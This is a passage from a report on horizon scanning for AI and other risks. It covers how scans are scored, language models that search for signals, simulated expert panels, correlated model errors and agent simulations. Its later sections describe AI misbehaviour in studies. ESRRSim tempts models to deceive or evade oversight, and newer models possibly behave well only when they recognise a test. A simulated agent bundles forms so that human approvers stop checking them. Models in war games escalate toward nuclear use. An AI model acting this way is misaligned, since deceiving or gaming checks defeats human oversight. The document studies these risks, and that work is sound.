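Eleven out of 15 is a good result for issues that the panel chose partly because few people knew about them. But Sutherland led both the original scan and the review, and an independent reviewer might have scored it lower. Some of the issues weren't entirely new. Marine scientists, for example, had been writing about microplastics since at least 2004. The result also doesn't measure how many of the decade's important developments were missing from the list.

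A British study of health technology came closer to a full test. The National Horizon Scanning Centre had predicted which new technologies would have a significant impact on the health service. *Assessing the Accuracy of Forecasting* (Simpson, Hyde and colleagues, 2004) treated these predictions like the results of a medical test, comparing each one with experts' opinions of the technology's actual impact three to five years later.

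The centre had picked out 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter and passed over 73% of those that didn't. Only 14% of its picks proved important, because very few new technologies do. For a health service that mostly wants to avoid surprises, a more useful figure than the 14% is that 98% of the technologies the centre passed over turned out to be unimportant. The 71% is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 36% to 92%, and the experts' opinions were an imperfect standard.

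For AI there are forecasts to check rather than scans, and the forecasters have underestimated technical progress. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and runs forecasting tournaments, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares forecasts from the institute's 2022 tournament with what AI systems had achieved by mid-2025, and shows the same tendency. The table gives the probabilities that experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent forecasting record) assigned to the results that occurred.

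| What AI systems achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four questions are closely related, so a single mistake about how quickly language models would improve could explain all the errors. The questions also concern what AI can do, and people can expect a capability too late while worrying too much about the harm it will cause. Still, the errors are all in the same direction, which matters for scans in which experts estimate when an issue will emerge. If they say five years, the issue's owner should probably check on it well before then.

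Measured trends can also become outdated. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete alone was doubling faster than before, and that recent models had exceeded its previous trends.

### How to score a scan

When the organisers publish their list, they need to state what would count as each issue materialising, and by what date, so that the list can be scored later. "AI agents become a security problem" is so vague that it will always come true. A prediction should be specific enough that it could turn out to be false, such as "By the end of 2028, an attacker takes over a company's agent by buying an expired web address that it trusts".

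When the time is up, people who took no part in the scan draw up their own list of the important events in the field. They should do this before they look at the scan, or they will tend to remember the events it mentioned. They can then work out four things:

- The hit rate is the share of listed issues that materialised.
- The coverage is the share of later events that the scan had listed.
- The third is the lead time of each warning.
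- The last is a record of whether anybody acted because of the warning, and what they did.

In this invented example, two panels each list 20 issues. Three years later, reviewers find that 25 important events have happened. Seventeen were widely discussed risks when the panels met, and the other eight surprised almost everyone. Each listed issue that came true matches one event.

| | Panel that chose familiar issues | Panel that chose obscure issues |
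|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 16 of 20 (80%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Coverage of all events | 16 of 25 (64%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Coverage of the surprises | 1 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

The familiar panel scores much higher on the first two measures, but it did so by listing issues such as "criminals will use AI for fraud", which was already happening. Someone who had listed the 20 risks that newspapers mentioned most often the year before might have got 15 right, only one fewer than the panel. A horizon scan is meant to foresee surprises, and the other panel foresaw most of them, although it was wrong about three-quarters of its list.

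Reviewers should therefore compare every scan with a simple list of this kind and count the surprises separately. They need a fair way to decide what was a surprise, because most events seem obvious afterwards. For issues the scan listed, they can check whether panellists had heard of each one before, if the organisers asked and kept the answers. For events that nobody listed, they can check how much people had published about the risk before the scan.

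The obscure panel's five hits must also pass the other two tests. Suppose the events came 2, 5, 9, 14 and 20 months after the list appeared. If a typical safeguard takes six months to put in place, the first two warnings came too late to help much. If somebody acted on two of the other three, the scan produced two useful warnings. Investigating all 20 issues on the list at $20,000 each cost $400,000, or $200,000 per useful warning. That price is worth paying if one of the warnings limited the damage from an attack on a hospital, but not if both were about spam.

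Reviewers should also be careful about judging a panel on one list. With only 20 issues, an observed hit rate of 25% is compatible with a true rate of about 11% to 47%. Reviewers would need several years of lists to distinguish a skilled panel from a lucky one.

### When a warning prevents the event

Early-warning systems exist partly to help control how new technologies spread, so a correct prediction can lead to action that makes it look wrong. Simpson and colleagues pointed out that this is a problem for their own results, and it also applies to the oyster warning. If Australia never has an outbreak from second-hand equipment, the decontamination rule may have worked, or the equipment may never have been a danger.

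Reviewers can at least work out how much difference this makes. Suppose somebody acted on four of the obscure panel's 15 issues that didn't materialise. If all four were false alarms, the hit rate is still 25%. If action prevented all four, the panel was right about nine of its 20 issues, or 45%. The true rate is within that range.

They can narrow the range by checking whether the hazard was real. Australian inspectors could test used equipment for the virus on arrival, before anyone cleans it. A company that stops its agents from trusting expired web addresses could search its old logs to see how often the agents had visited one. If a thorough search didn't find the hazard, that would be evidence against the warning, though finding it wouldn't prove that harm would have followed.

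Reviewers can also look at what happened to those who ignored the warning. If several developers left their agents unprotected and attackers took over some of those agents, the developers that acted probably avoided a real threat. This comparison is weaker if the developers that acted were more careful in general, or if attackers had less reason to target them.

If a panel claims that its warning prevented an event, it should be able to name who acted, when, and how their action would have stopped the event. Otherwise, it could explain away every false alarm this way. If nobody acted and the event didn't happen, the warning didn't prevent it. The panel may have been wrong, or everyone may have been lucky. The issue's owner can make this easier to judge by writing down, before acting, what they expect to happen if nobody acts.

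## Using language models to read for signals and stand in for experts

A conservation panel reads for several months and then publishes a list, so a signal that appears a week later may not be considered for another year. Language models can read every day, and some organisations now use them to search large collections of documents for signals. Researchers have also tried using them in place of the experts who judge the results.

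### Reading for signals

In 2018 a British public-health team spent half of each day searching nearly a hundred online sources for rumours of disease. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025) report in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* that the UK Health Security Agency has since tried language models for part of this work. The models read news from GDELT, a database covering more than 100 languages. They remove duplicates and summarise the disease or symptom, place and time described in each remaining report.

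A similar system for AI risks could work like this:

1. A program collects new incident reports, system cards, papers and forum posts every day.
2. A model translates them and discards any that don't describe an AI system doing something harmful or unexpected.
3. It groups the rest by what happened, whatever words the writers used.
4. It summarises each group, with links to the documents.
5. It compares the summaries with a list of known risks and flags those that match nothing on it.

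Grouping by meaning is probably the most useful part, because it also works for failures that have no name yet. One developer might write that an agent "followed a dead link" and another that it "fetched from a parked domain". A model could recognise both reports as cases of agents trusting expired web addresses, which a keyword search would miss. Filtering is the riskiest part, because nobody will read a document that the model wrongly discards.

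*Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval* (2025) explains that emerging signals sit in "grey literature", material outside academic journals, and that there is far too much of it to read by hand. *AI in Strategic Foresight*, by the OECD and World Economic Forum, draws on a survey of 167 practitioners, most of whom already use AI to scan for signals. Many said it saves them a lot of time. According to the World Economic Forum's *What AI's role in strategic foresight tells us about the future* (2025), they also complained that the output often feels derivative and that the dominance of English-language and Western sources can hide weak signals from elsewhere.

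In 2024, Miles and colleagues asked a chatbot for early signals of a disease outbreak, and it listed eight sensible types, such as bird deaths and school absences. They then asked what might predict the spread of a disease beyond the first outbreak. It gave practically the same list, although spread depends more on things like travel and crowding. When they asked whether reports of bird flu causing conjunctivitis in cattle were a weak signal, it described the implications without answering the question. It was more careful about a rise in web searches for conjunctivitis, offering innocent explanations first.

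Language models can suggest signals as well as find them in documents, and the OECD counts generative AI among its unconventional sources of signals. A model that reads documents can point to the one behind each signal, but a model asked to suggest signals may only recombine what people have already written, or make something up. Organisers can treat each suggestion as a tip and add it to the long list once somebody finds a dated document that supports it. *Beyond Words* (Esposito, Palagiano and colleagues, 2024) found that human experts analysed security risks more accurately than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but that models with access to relevant documents fabricated least and uncovered hidden risks.

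Newer models still have difficulty identifying which signals will matter. *BackTrend* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) traced 25 AI research topics that were well established by 2024 back to 66 research directions that had started out obscure and later grown. It tested whether seven AI systems could name these directions using only evidence from before 2024. The best system's ten most confident guesses covered 18.5% of them. One research agent covered 6.6% without searching the literature and 18.2% with eight rounds of searching, but only 10.4% when it could search without limit.

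These scores partly understate the systems' performance. Two annotators reviewed a sample of the guesses that matched nothing on the list, and one judged 57% of them to be plausible signals, the other 49%. The typical wrong guess was close to a real signal but was about a neighbouring problem, or was too broad or too narrow. But the systems also had advantages that a scanner lacks. Zhou and colleagues gave them the topics that had become important, and some of the models had trained on text from after 2023, so they may have reproduced answers from their training data.

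### A Delphi panel without people

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced everyone in a Delphi study, including the facilitator, with instances of a language model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The user writes down the quantity to estimate, the assumptions and the evidence. Every panellist gets the same briefing.
2. The user creates the panel by giving one model several personas, each with a job, a background and a way of reasoning. The five for cyber security include a malware analyst who works up from technical details and a former intelligence analyst who starts from how attackers have behaved.
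3. The panel goes through ordinary Delphi rounds, in which each instance gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another instance acts as the facilitator and summarises the answers between rounds, without recommending a number.
4. A program combines the final answers, usually as a mean, or as a median if a few very large answers would distort the mean.

Lorenz and Fritz first tested panels on questions with known answers, using three benchmarks that record how often various AI agents succeed at hacking tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked a panel of five to estimate it from the other results and descriptions of the agents. The table shows the average error in percentage points for panels built on two models from 2025.

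| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 panel | Claude Opus 4.1 panel | Guessing the average of the other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 5.7 | 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 4.5 | 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 | 4.9 | 16.7 |

The estimates correlated with the true values at 0.91 to 0.98. On BountyBench, much of the correlation came from knowing that agents patch software better than they detect flaws, and within each type of task it was 0.71. The panels did use the evidence, though. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on Cybench and CyberGym fell below zero. Memory doesn't explain the Cybench result either, because the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the scores without a briefing. But the panellists' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The tests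 also used a single round, so they did not measure whether revision helps.

Lorenz and Fritz then used simulated panels to repeat three studies that had used human experts, this time with two rounds. One study had asked two human panels how likely an attacker with AI help would be to develop working malware. The GPT-5.1 panel differed from the first human panel by 5.0 points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The simulated panels did worse on open-ended numbers. In a ransomware study, the experts started from ten active attackers and estimated how many there would be with the most capable AI. The human median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Opus 4.1's was 175. In a study of sea-level rise, both models' medians for 2050 under high warming were about half the human median.

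The ransomware study also shows how revision can go wrong. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that the average ransom when they do is $550,000. Four of the five panellists on each model multiplied the two and started from $165,000, although the human experts had all taken the question to mean the ransom when victims pay. The one Opus panellist that read it the same way first estimated $575,000, then cut its answer to $275,000 after the summary showed it was an outlier. Its GPT-5.1 counterpart kept its estimate and correctly explained the difference. Lorenz and Fritz found the misreading in the models' written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again. Every first-round estimate for the least capable AI was then within 6% of $550,000.

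Changing the persona varied the answers less than changing the model. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 points, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists saw the summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. An organiser who saw only one model's final round would see five simulated experts in near-perfect agreement.

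### What agreement between models is worth

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 models from 33 developers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The question came from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval, the most likely of four causes and a short explanation. Kauk ran each query five times, without web access, and averaged the answers.

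| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Range of the middle 90% | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation (percentage points) | 4.6 | 23.0 |

Averaging five runs slightly narrows the spread of the models' answers. Judging by Kauk's figures on variation between runs, single answers would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, still only a quarter of the researchers'.

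Kauk warns that the 241 answers are not independent judgements, so they should not be counted as 241 votes for 10%. The models trained on much of the same text, which probably included published surveys of experts, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Models released since March 2026 agreed more closely than older ones, which could mean that they understand the risk better or that they share more training data. More expensive models gave higher estimates, but price is only a rough guide to capability. A simulated panel on this question would show a consensus that human experts don't have, and would hide their disagreement about catastrophe, which was one of the more informative results of the MIT Delphi.

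Tests with known answers show how often models make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one contradicts the other. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

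A short calculation with invented numbers shows what this does to a panel. Suppose 20 simulated experts estimate the probability of an event. Each expert's error has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, so its variance is 100, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's average of 0.39. The variance of the panel's mean is the sum of the 20 variances and the 380 covariances, divided by 20 squared:

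(20 × 100 + 380 × 0.4 × 100) / 400 = 43

If the errors were independent, the covariances would be zero and the variance would be only 5. Dividing 100 by 43 shows that the 20 experts are equivalent to about 2.3 independent ones. In general, n experts whose errors have a correlation of c are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)c) independent experts. This is a standard statistical result, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it in the same way.

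| Size of panel | Worth if correlation is 0.1 | Worth if correlation is 0.4 | Worth if correlation is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 6.9 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 9.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Adding more simulated experts soon stops helping. At a correlation of 0.4, even a million of them would provide only as much information as 2.5 independent ones. The formula also overstates the benefit, because it leaves out any bias that all the models share. If every model underestimates a risk by 10 points, the average will too.

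Real panels fit this pattern. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels and found them worth about 2.6 effective votes. The correlation was 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, so using several developers' models helps, but not much. Human annotators also share some mistakes, though fewer, and Kohli's measure gave them 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. More accurate models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that their errors were more strongly correlated.

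Forecasts seem to have the same problem, although the evidence is harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared models from three developers on 568 questions with known outcomes and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Some of that correlation is unavoidable, because Spiro defines error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1), so a surprising outcome gives every sensible forecaster a large error in the same direction. The 0.77 therefore overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common, and the human range may not be comparable.

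### Testing a panel when nobody knows the answer

Horizon scans deal with questions that have no known answers. Simulated panels can't be tested on such questions, so their success in tests is weaker evidence than it looks. When an answer is known, somebody has already noticed the issue, defined it and collected data, and the result may be in the model's training data. Lorenz and Fritz's panels never had to propose an issue, and they mostly estimated values that lay between others in the briefing. Their largest error on CyberGym was for an agent that outperformed every agent they had been shown, and a scan is meant to catch surprises of that kind.

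Agreement with human experts doesn't show that a model is right, because the experts may be wrong. Miles and colleagues asked a chatbot how 100 experts would vote on the likely cause of the next pandemic. It gave bacteria a substantial minority of the votes, while the real Brazilian panel overwhelmingly expected a virus. Nobody can check either answer yet. Miles and colleagues sensibly suggest asking the experts why the two differ, in case the experts have settled on one view too easily.

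Users can still check a model before relying on it, for example by asking about events that happened after its training data ends. They could take a model trained before July 2026, give it only documents from before that month, and see whether it flags the networks where developers test their agents. A model with later training data might remember the Hugging Face break-in. Telling it to ignore what it knows isn't enough, so the model's training data must end before the event and the search tool must block later documents. Spiro flagged 27% of his questions as probable leaks because all three models had been extremely confident and right.

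Organisers can test how well a language model finds signals by planting invented ones among the documents it reads. Suppose they write 20 realistic reports of invented failures, in several languages and without standard terms, and hide them among 5,000 real documents. If the system flags 14, it has found 70%, though with so few reports the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. The organisers should also count how many ordinary documents it flags, since a system that flags everything would find all 20. The test can show that a system misses reports in Portuguese, for instance, but not that it would recognise a danger nobody has imagined, because somebody had to imagine the planted ones. The organisers must remove the invented reports afterwards, or those failures may end up on the scan's list.

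To check whether a model's issues are new, a human panel can write its own list before seeing the model's. The organisers then set aside the model's issues that also appear on the panel's list, and check the rest for familiar issues as they would a human shortlist. If the model proposed 40 issues and only two were both new to the panel and worth investigating, it added two issues. The comparison only works if the panellists write their list without using a chatbot.

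The simplest way to check whether personas help is to run the same prompt without them. Iadisernia and Camassa (2025) did this in *Prompting for Policy*, using GPT-4o and the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of forecasters. They gave the model 2,368 economists' personas and compared the results with 100 runs that had none. The model was about as accurate as the human panel, including on data from after its training, but the personas made no measurable difference. The personas' forecasts also varied too little to reflect a realistic range of views. For inflation in the following year, their typical standard deviation was 0.04 percentage points, compared with 0.24 among the human forecasters.

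Some evidence favours personas. Iadisernia and Camassa discuss an earlier study of the American equivalent of that survey, in which forecasts became less accurate without personas modelled on the real participants. But *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found no positive effect from any prompt in its main preregistered test. A user who gets the same answers without personas should report them as one model's view, because attributing them to a panel would suggest a diversity of opinion that isn't there.

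### What a cheap scanner can add

The best argument for using language models in horizon scanning is that they are cheap enough to do work that people would otherwise not do at all. A three-round human Delphi typically takes three to four months. Lorenz and Fritz's GPT-5.1 panel repeated the ransomware study in 11 minutes for $11, or about 11 cents per query. At that price, querying a model about all 780 pairs of 40 candidate issues would cost about $86, so organisers would not need to shorten the list first. They can also rerun the estimates whenever new information arrives. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the sea-level briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%.

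Correlated errors also do less damage if the models' answers aren't put to a vote. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Their majority vote was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, but at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. A long list only has to contain the important issues, since people can reject the rest later, so it can keep issues that only one model noticed and a majority vote would discard. Models are therefore much better suited to lengthening the list than to choosing the final 15.

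This division of work takes up people's time because they have to check what the models find. If a system flags 60 issues a week and each takes 15 minutes to check, the work takes 15 hours a week. Flagging fewer issues saves time but makes the system more likely to miss an important one.

People also need to check what the system discards. Suppose it rejects 10,000 documents in a month, and a scanner reads 200 of them at random and finds nothing useful. Up to about 1.5% of the rejects, or 150 documents, could still be useful. If the scanner does find a useful document, the organisers can correct the filter and run it again on the whole month's documents, which would be impractical for a human team.

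## Simulating agents and institutions to discover risks

Some researchers look for risks by having language models act out a situation, with different instances playing a company, its customers or a government. The researchers watch for consequences that nobody had thought to list, which a system that reads documents can't find. People have long done the same without computers, in tabletop exercises and war games.

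### What people learn from tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would handle an emergency talk through an invented one. A facilitator describes how it begins, for example with a hospital's AI scheduling system cancelling operations, and adds new developments as the discussion goes on. The participants explain what they would do and whom they would call. A war game adds opposing sides and an umpire who decides what each side's move achieves.

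Such exercises are good at exposing gaps in a plan. Within ten minutes, the group can discover that the hospital's manager and its software supplier each expect the other to switch the system off. This finding is reliable because the real manager and supplier are taking part. But the group learns nothing about how often the system will fail, since the facilitator decided that it would. The players also know that no patient is in danger, and in a day they see only one of the many ways events could unfold.

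Planners can run many more war games with language models than with people, as *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out. *AgentBnB* (2025) rebuilds Backdoors & Breaches, a tabletop exercise about responding to cyberattacks, with agents driven by a language model. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) instead applies the practices of war-game umpires to evaluations that an AI model judges. But when models replace the players, the exercise loses the answers of real participants, such as managers and suppliers, which were its most reliable part.

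### From a set of rules to a finding

A simulation with language models usually goes like this:

1. The organisers define the actors, and what each of them wants, knows and may do. They also set rules for what follows from each action.
2. They run the simulation many times and vary the conditions, such as who moves first, how much the actors remember and which model plays whom.
3. They search the transcripts for outcomes that nobody wrote into the set-up.
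4. They remove one suspected cause at a time and run the simulation again to see whether the outcome disappears.
5. They take the plausible outcomes to people who know the field, or test them on a real system.

Suppose the organisers simulate a visa office under the rule from the Risk-Worlds example, which requires a person to approve every form an agent submits. In 14 of 200 runs (the numbers are invented), the agent starts bundling forms so that the approver can accept 50 at once, and the approver stops opening them. The organisers suspect either the daily deadline or the "select all" button in the simulated software. Bundling still happens in 13 of 200 runs without the deadline, but never without the button.

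The 14 runs suggest that the agent itself can make careless approval easier, a risk the organisers hadn't considered. The reruns show that, with these models and rules, a bulk-approval button can defeat the safeguard. The organisers can't conclude that 7% of real offices will have this problem, because that depends on how closely the simulated clerks resemble real ones. But they can investigate the risk without that estimate, by checking whether the real software has such a button and how quickly real approvers click through a pile of forms.

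Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Microphysics*, set similar standards for simulations of AI agents. The simulation should produce the phenomenon and identify the process behind it, and evidence from real use should support that explanation. In their experiment, agents repeatedly browsed a feed of 48 randomly ordered news items and endorsed almost exclusively those in the first few positions. Visible likes had some effect on which of those items they chose, but even very popular items further down went unselected. Anyone who controls the ranking could therefore steer what a whole population of agents pays attention to.

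This result is easier to believe than one about visa clerks, because a language model playing an AI agent is itself an AI agent, while one playing a clerk may imitate the clerk badly. Still, Pierucci and colleagues report no comparison with agents on a live platform, although that comparison is the last step of their own method.

### Following advice to its consequences

A chatbot's advice can look harmless but cause harm when someone follows it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, tried to catch such advice by having a model project its possible consequences. Given a question and a draft answer, the model lists events that could follow, then events that could follow from those, and so on. It labels each event with a likelihood, a severity and a time frame of days, months or years. The search stops at a set depth, or when every new event seems unlikely. The model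 then describes how the most likely and most serious events would affect particular groups of people, and uses these descriptions to rewrite the answer.

GPT-4o, acting as judge, usually rated the rewritten answers above those from other methods. When GPT-4o-mini generated both the answers and the projections, its answers beat those from a method based on debate between models 99% of the time on short, direct requests for harmful help. On a set that includes requests buried in long stories, its answers won only 50% of the time and lost 39%. The projections also improved detection of indirect harm by more than 20% on 100 new prompts.

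None of this measures foresight, since a wrong forecast can still lead to a safer answer. The 100 prompts also favour harms that a language model can already think of, because a language model drafted the long-term consequences before human annotators checked them. When Sun and colleagues classified the errors in the projected chains of events, 71.6% were causal inconsistencies and only 1.4% were factual. Most of the errors were therefore in how one event led to the next, which the whole method relies on.

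Sun and colleagues also tested the simulator on a historical case, the Volkswagen emissions scandal ("Dieselgate"), in which software made cars run more cleanly when it detected an official test. In the prompt, the leader of a car engineering team asks for software that recognises emissions tests and adjusts the engine to pass them. Sun and colleagues left the year and all names out of the prompt. The model at first explained how to build the software. After the simulator projected an official investigation and a public outcry, the model strongly advised against building it.

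Even with the names left out, though, the model may recognise the scandal from years of news coverage in its training data. Software that recognises an emissions test is so distinctive that many people could name the company from the prompt alone. The helpful first answer doesn't rule this out, because a model can have information about a scandal and not use it until something prompts it to consider consequences. An investigation is also easy to guess without knowing the case, because the prompt describes cheating a regulator.

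A simple check is to ask the model which real case the prompt resembles. If it names Volkswagen, leaving out the names didn't hide the case. As with models that read documents, a better test would use only events from after the training data ends. It would also include many decisions that turned out well, because a simulator that predicted a scandal after every decision would have passed the Dieselgate test. WarAgent, a 2024 project that *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes, replays both world wars with language-model agents. It has the same training-data problem, since its models trained on text about how those wars began and ended.

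### Stories in which a law works

In an early attempt to simulate a law's effects, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024, *Simulating Policy Impacts*) used GPT-4 to write short stories about harm from generative AI in the news media, set in the United States in 2029. They then gave the model the text of Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency about certain AI systems, and had it rewrite each story as if that law were in force. The 234 people who rated the stories found the originals plausible (3.94 out of 5 on average) and judged the harm in the rewritten versions 0.38 points less severe. Severity fell more for harms to workers (0.63 points) and did not change significantly for harms to security or social cohesion.

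GPT-4 generated each story, including how well the law worked in it, so the ratings don't show that Article 50 will do more for workers than for security. In one story, a reader stuck in partisan news sees the label "AI-generated", starts to question what she reads and looks for opposing arguments. In another, a fake political scandal gets the same label, and news consumers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. Raters naturally found these versions less severe. The stories assume that readers notice such labels, but policymakers need to know whether real readers do. The method is still useful for revealing that assumption, which an experiment with real readers could test.

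GPT-4 was also a poor source of new harms. Given only the broad theme of well-being, it wrote about mental harm nine times out of ten and never about physical harm. Barnett and colleagues therefore supplied 50 specific harms from an earlier list based on stories written by people, but GPT-4 produced enough usable stories for only 39 of them. A newer model might suggest a wider range of harms, but organisers would have to check.

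### Giving a model a reason to cheat

Some simulations are used to study the models themselves. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) describes ESRRSim, a system that generates situations in which a model might gain by deceiving someone, exploiting a badly set goal or evading oversight. It starts from seven categories of known risk. One agent drafts a scenario without seeing earlier ones, so that it won't imitate them. Another checks that the draft is realistic, fits the intended risk and differs enough from the scenarios already accepted. Other agents turn the scenario into a prompt that never mentions a test, and write checklists for scoring the tested model's answer and its written reasoning.

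The team gave 1,052 scenarios to 11 open-weight models. A judge model ticked the checklist items that applied. Items that were stronger evidence carried more weight, and a score above 0.3 out of 1 counted as a detection. With 12 equally weighted items, four ticks would be enough. The table shows the models with the highest and lowest rates, each alongside another model from the same family.

| Model | Detection rate |
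|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 70.53% |
| GLM-5 (newer) | 14.45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.72% |
| Qwen3.5-397B (newer) | 31.46% |

The newer models may have better training, or they may be better at recognising a test and behaving well until it is over. Kumarage and colleagues acknowledge that their results fit both explanations. Scenarios designed to reveal whether a model notices that it is being watched had the lowest average rate, 28.94%, compared with 56.81% for scenarios based on strategic games. That is some evidence for test recognition, but the two types of scenario also target different risks. Pairs of scenarios that differ only in their hints of a test would be more informative, because a model that behaved worse without the hints was probably responding to them.

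The team designed the scenarios to tempt these models, and some involve games in which bluffing is a normal move, so the percentages don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. The 95% confidence interval for GLM-5, 12.45% to 16.70%, accounts only for chance variation among such scenarios, not for how they differ from the work people actually give to agents.

Models also did most of the quality control. Kimi-K2-Thinking wrote the scenarios, helped to rate them and was one of the 11 models tested. Two human experts gave 70 of the scenarios 2.34 out of 3 for creating a real opportunity for bad behaviour, while the models gave the full set 2.92.

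ESRRSim provides evidence that a model can deceive or cheat under the conditions in a given scenario, if the judge read the answer correctly. It may also find new ways for a known risk to arise, but a risk category beyond its existing seven would have to come from another source.

### How closely simulated people resemble real ones

Simulating an institution requires simulating the people in it. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how realistic simulated people are by using 12 language models to try to reproduce 30 findings from 15 studies of human participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, the models' average scores ranged from 50 to 64.

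Eleven of the tests concern behaviour, for example whether people disclose more about themselves on a casual website than on a formal one. The benchmark's formula gives a score of 50 to a simulation in which the website makes no difference, so a score of 50 doesn't mean that the model was half right. If 70% disclose on the casual site and 50% on the formal one, the score is about 54. The median behaviour score was 51.5, which corresponds to a behaviour only about 1.15 times as common in one condition as in the other. The formula also gives higher scores to bigger differences, whether or not they match the human figures. Some set-ups scored above 95, which requires a ratio of more than 60 to 1 and more likely reflects exaggeration than realism.

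Larger models weren't reliably better. GPT-4.1 had the lowest average, 50.4, while the smaller GPT-4.1-Mini scored 61.0. Li and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be worse at imitating the shortcuts people take when making security decisions.

The results also depended heavily on the prompt. In the website test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 76 when each persona had only an age, sex, education and income, but 1 when the personas also had attitudes relevant to the test, because they then distrusted the casual site and trusted the formal one. On a survey question about shredding documents, 754 of 759 personas with such attitudes gave the most careful answer, and only one mentioned a lack of equipment. When their attitudes to privacy were described more generally, 125 mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder. The organisers of the visa simulation should therefore describe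 their clerks in several ways, because bundling that appears only when a clerk's description includes "busy" would mostly be an effect of the prompt.

Simulations in which models play governments are also hard to trust. *Managing Escalation* describes a 2024 study in which Rivera and colleagues had eight agents play countries in a 14-day crisis, choosing from 27 possible actions. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons, and their decisions followed no predictable pattern. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated US–China crisis. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the framing of the scenario. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses similar games to examine theories of international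 relations, but doesn't aim to claim that models behave like states or their leaders.

### Proposals for simulated societies

Some researchers want to simulate much more than one office or crisis. *CERN for AI* (2024), by Bojić, Cinelli and colleagues, proposes testing and aligning language models inside a virtual copy of the real world populated by many agents. *Agentic World Analysis (AWA)* (2026) would supplement conventional mathematical models with agents that use different areas of expertise to reason about how a social or environmental system might develop. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) argues that simulated stress tests could let governments prevent harm rather than react to it, but warns that agents could also rehearse harmful plans in simulation.

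Doubts about these simulations are mostly about what people will conclude from the results. *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), which places extremist agents in simulated societies, warns that readers could form misleading ideas about social groups if they take the results as evidence about real societies. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats such simulations as scientific instruments but teaches students to question whether human concepts such as collective intelligence apply to them. *Save 2050* (2026) proposes a worldwide prediction system. One danger it lists is that a simulator's bias could become institutionalised, and its remedies include running competing simulators.

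Making a simulation bigger doesn't address these doubts. Thousands of agents that run on one model share its mistakes, just as simulated panels do.

A much smaller design provides the best evidence that simulation can help people find risks. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) starts with a few roles connected to an AI product, such as developer and regulator. A model then adds roles that influence the product or are affected by it, and repeats this for each new role. Agents playing these roles exchange ideas through a network, and the tool prioritizes risks from roles that connect otherwise separate groups. For a companion chatbot, the resulting risks scored about 1.1 points higher for novelty on a five-point scale than those from a single model, and were no less plausible or severe.

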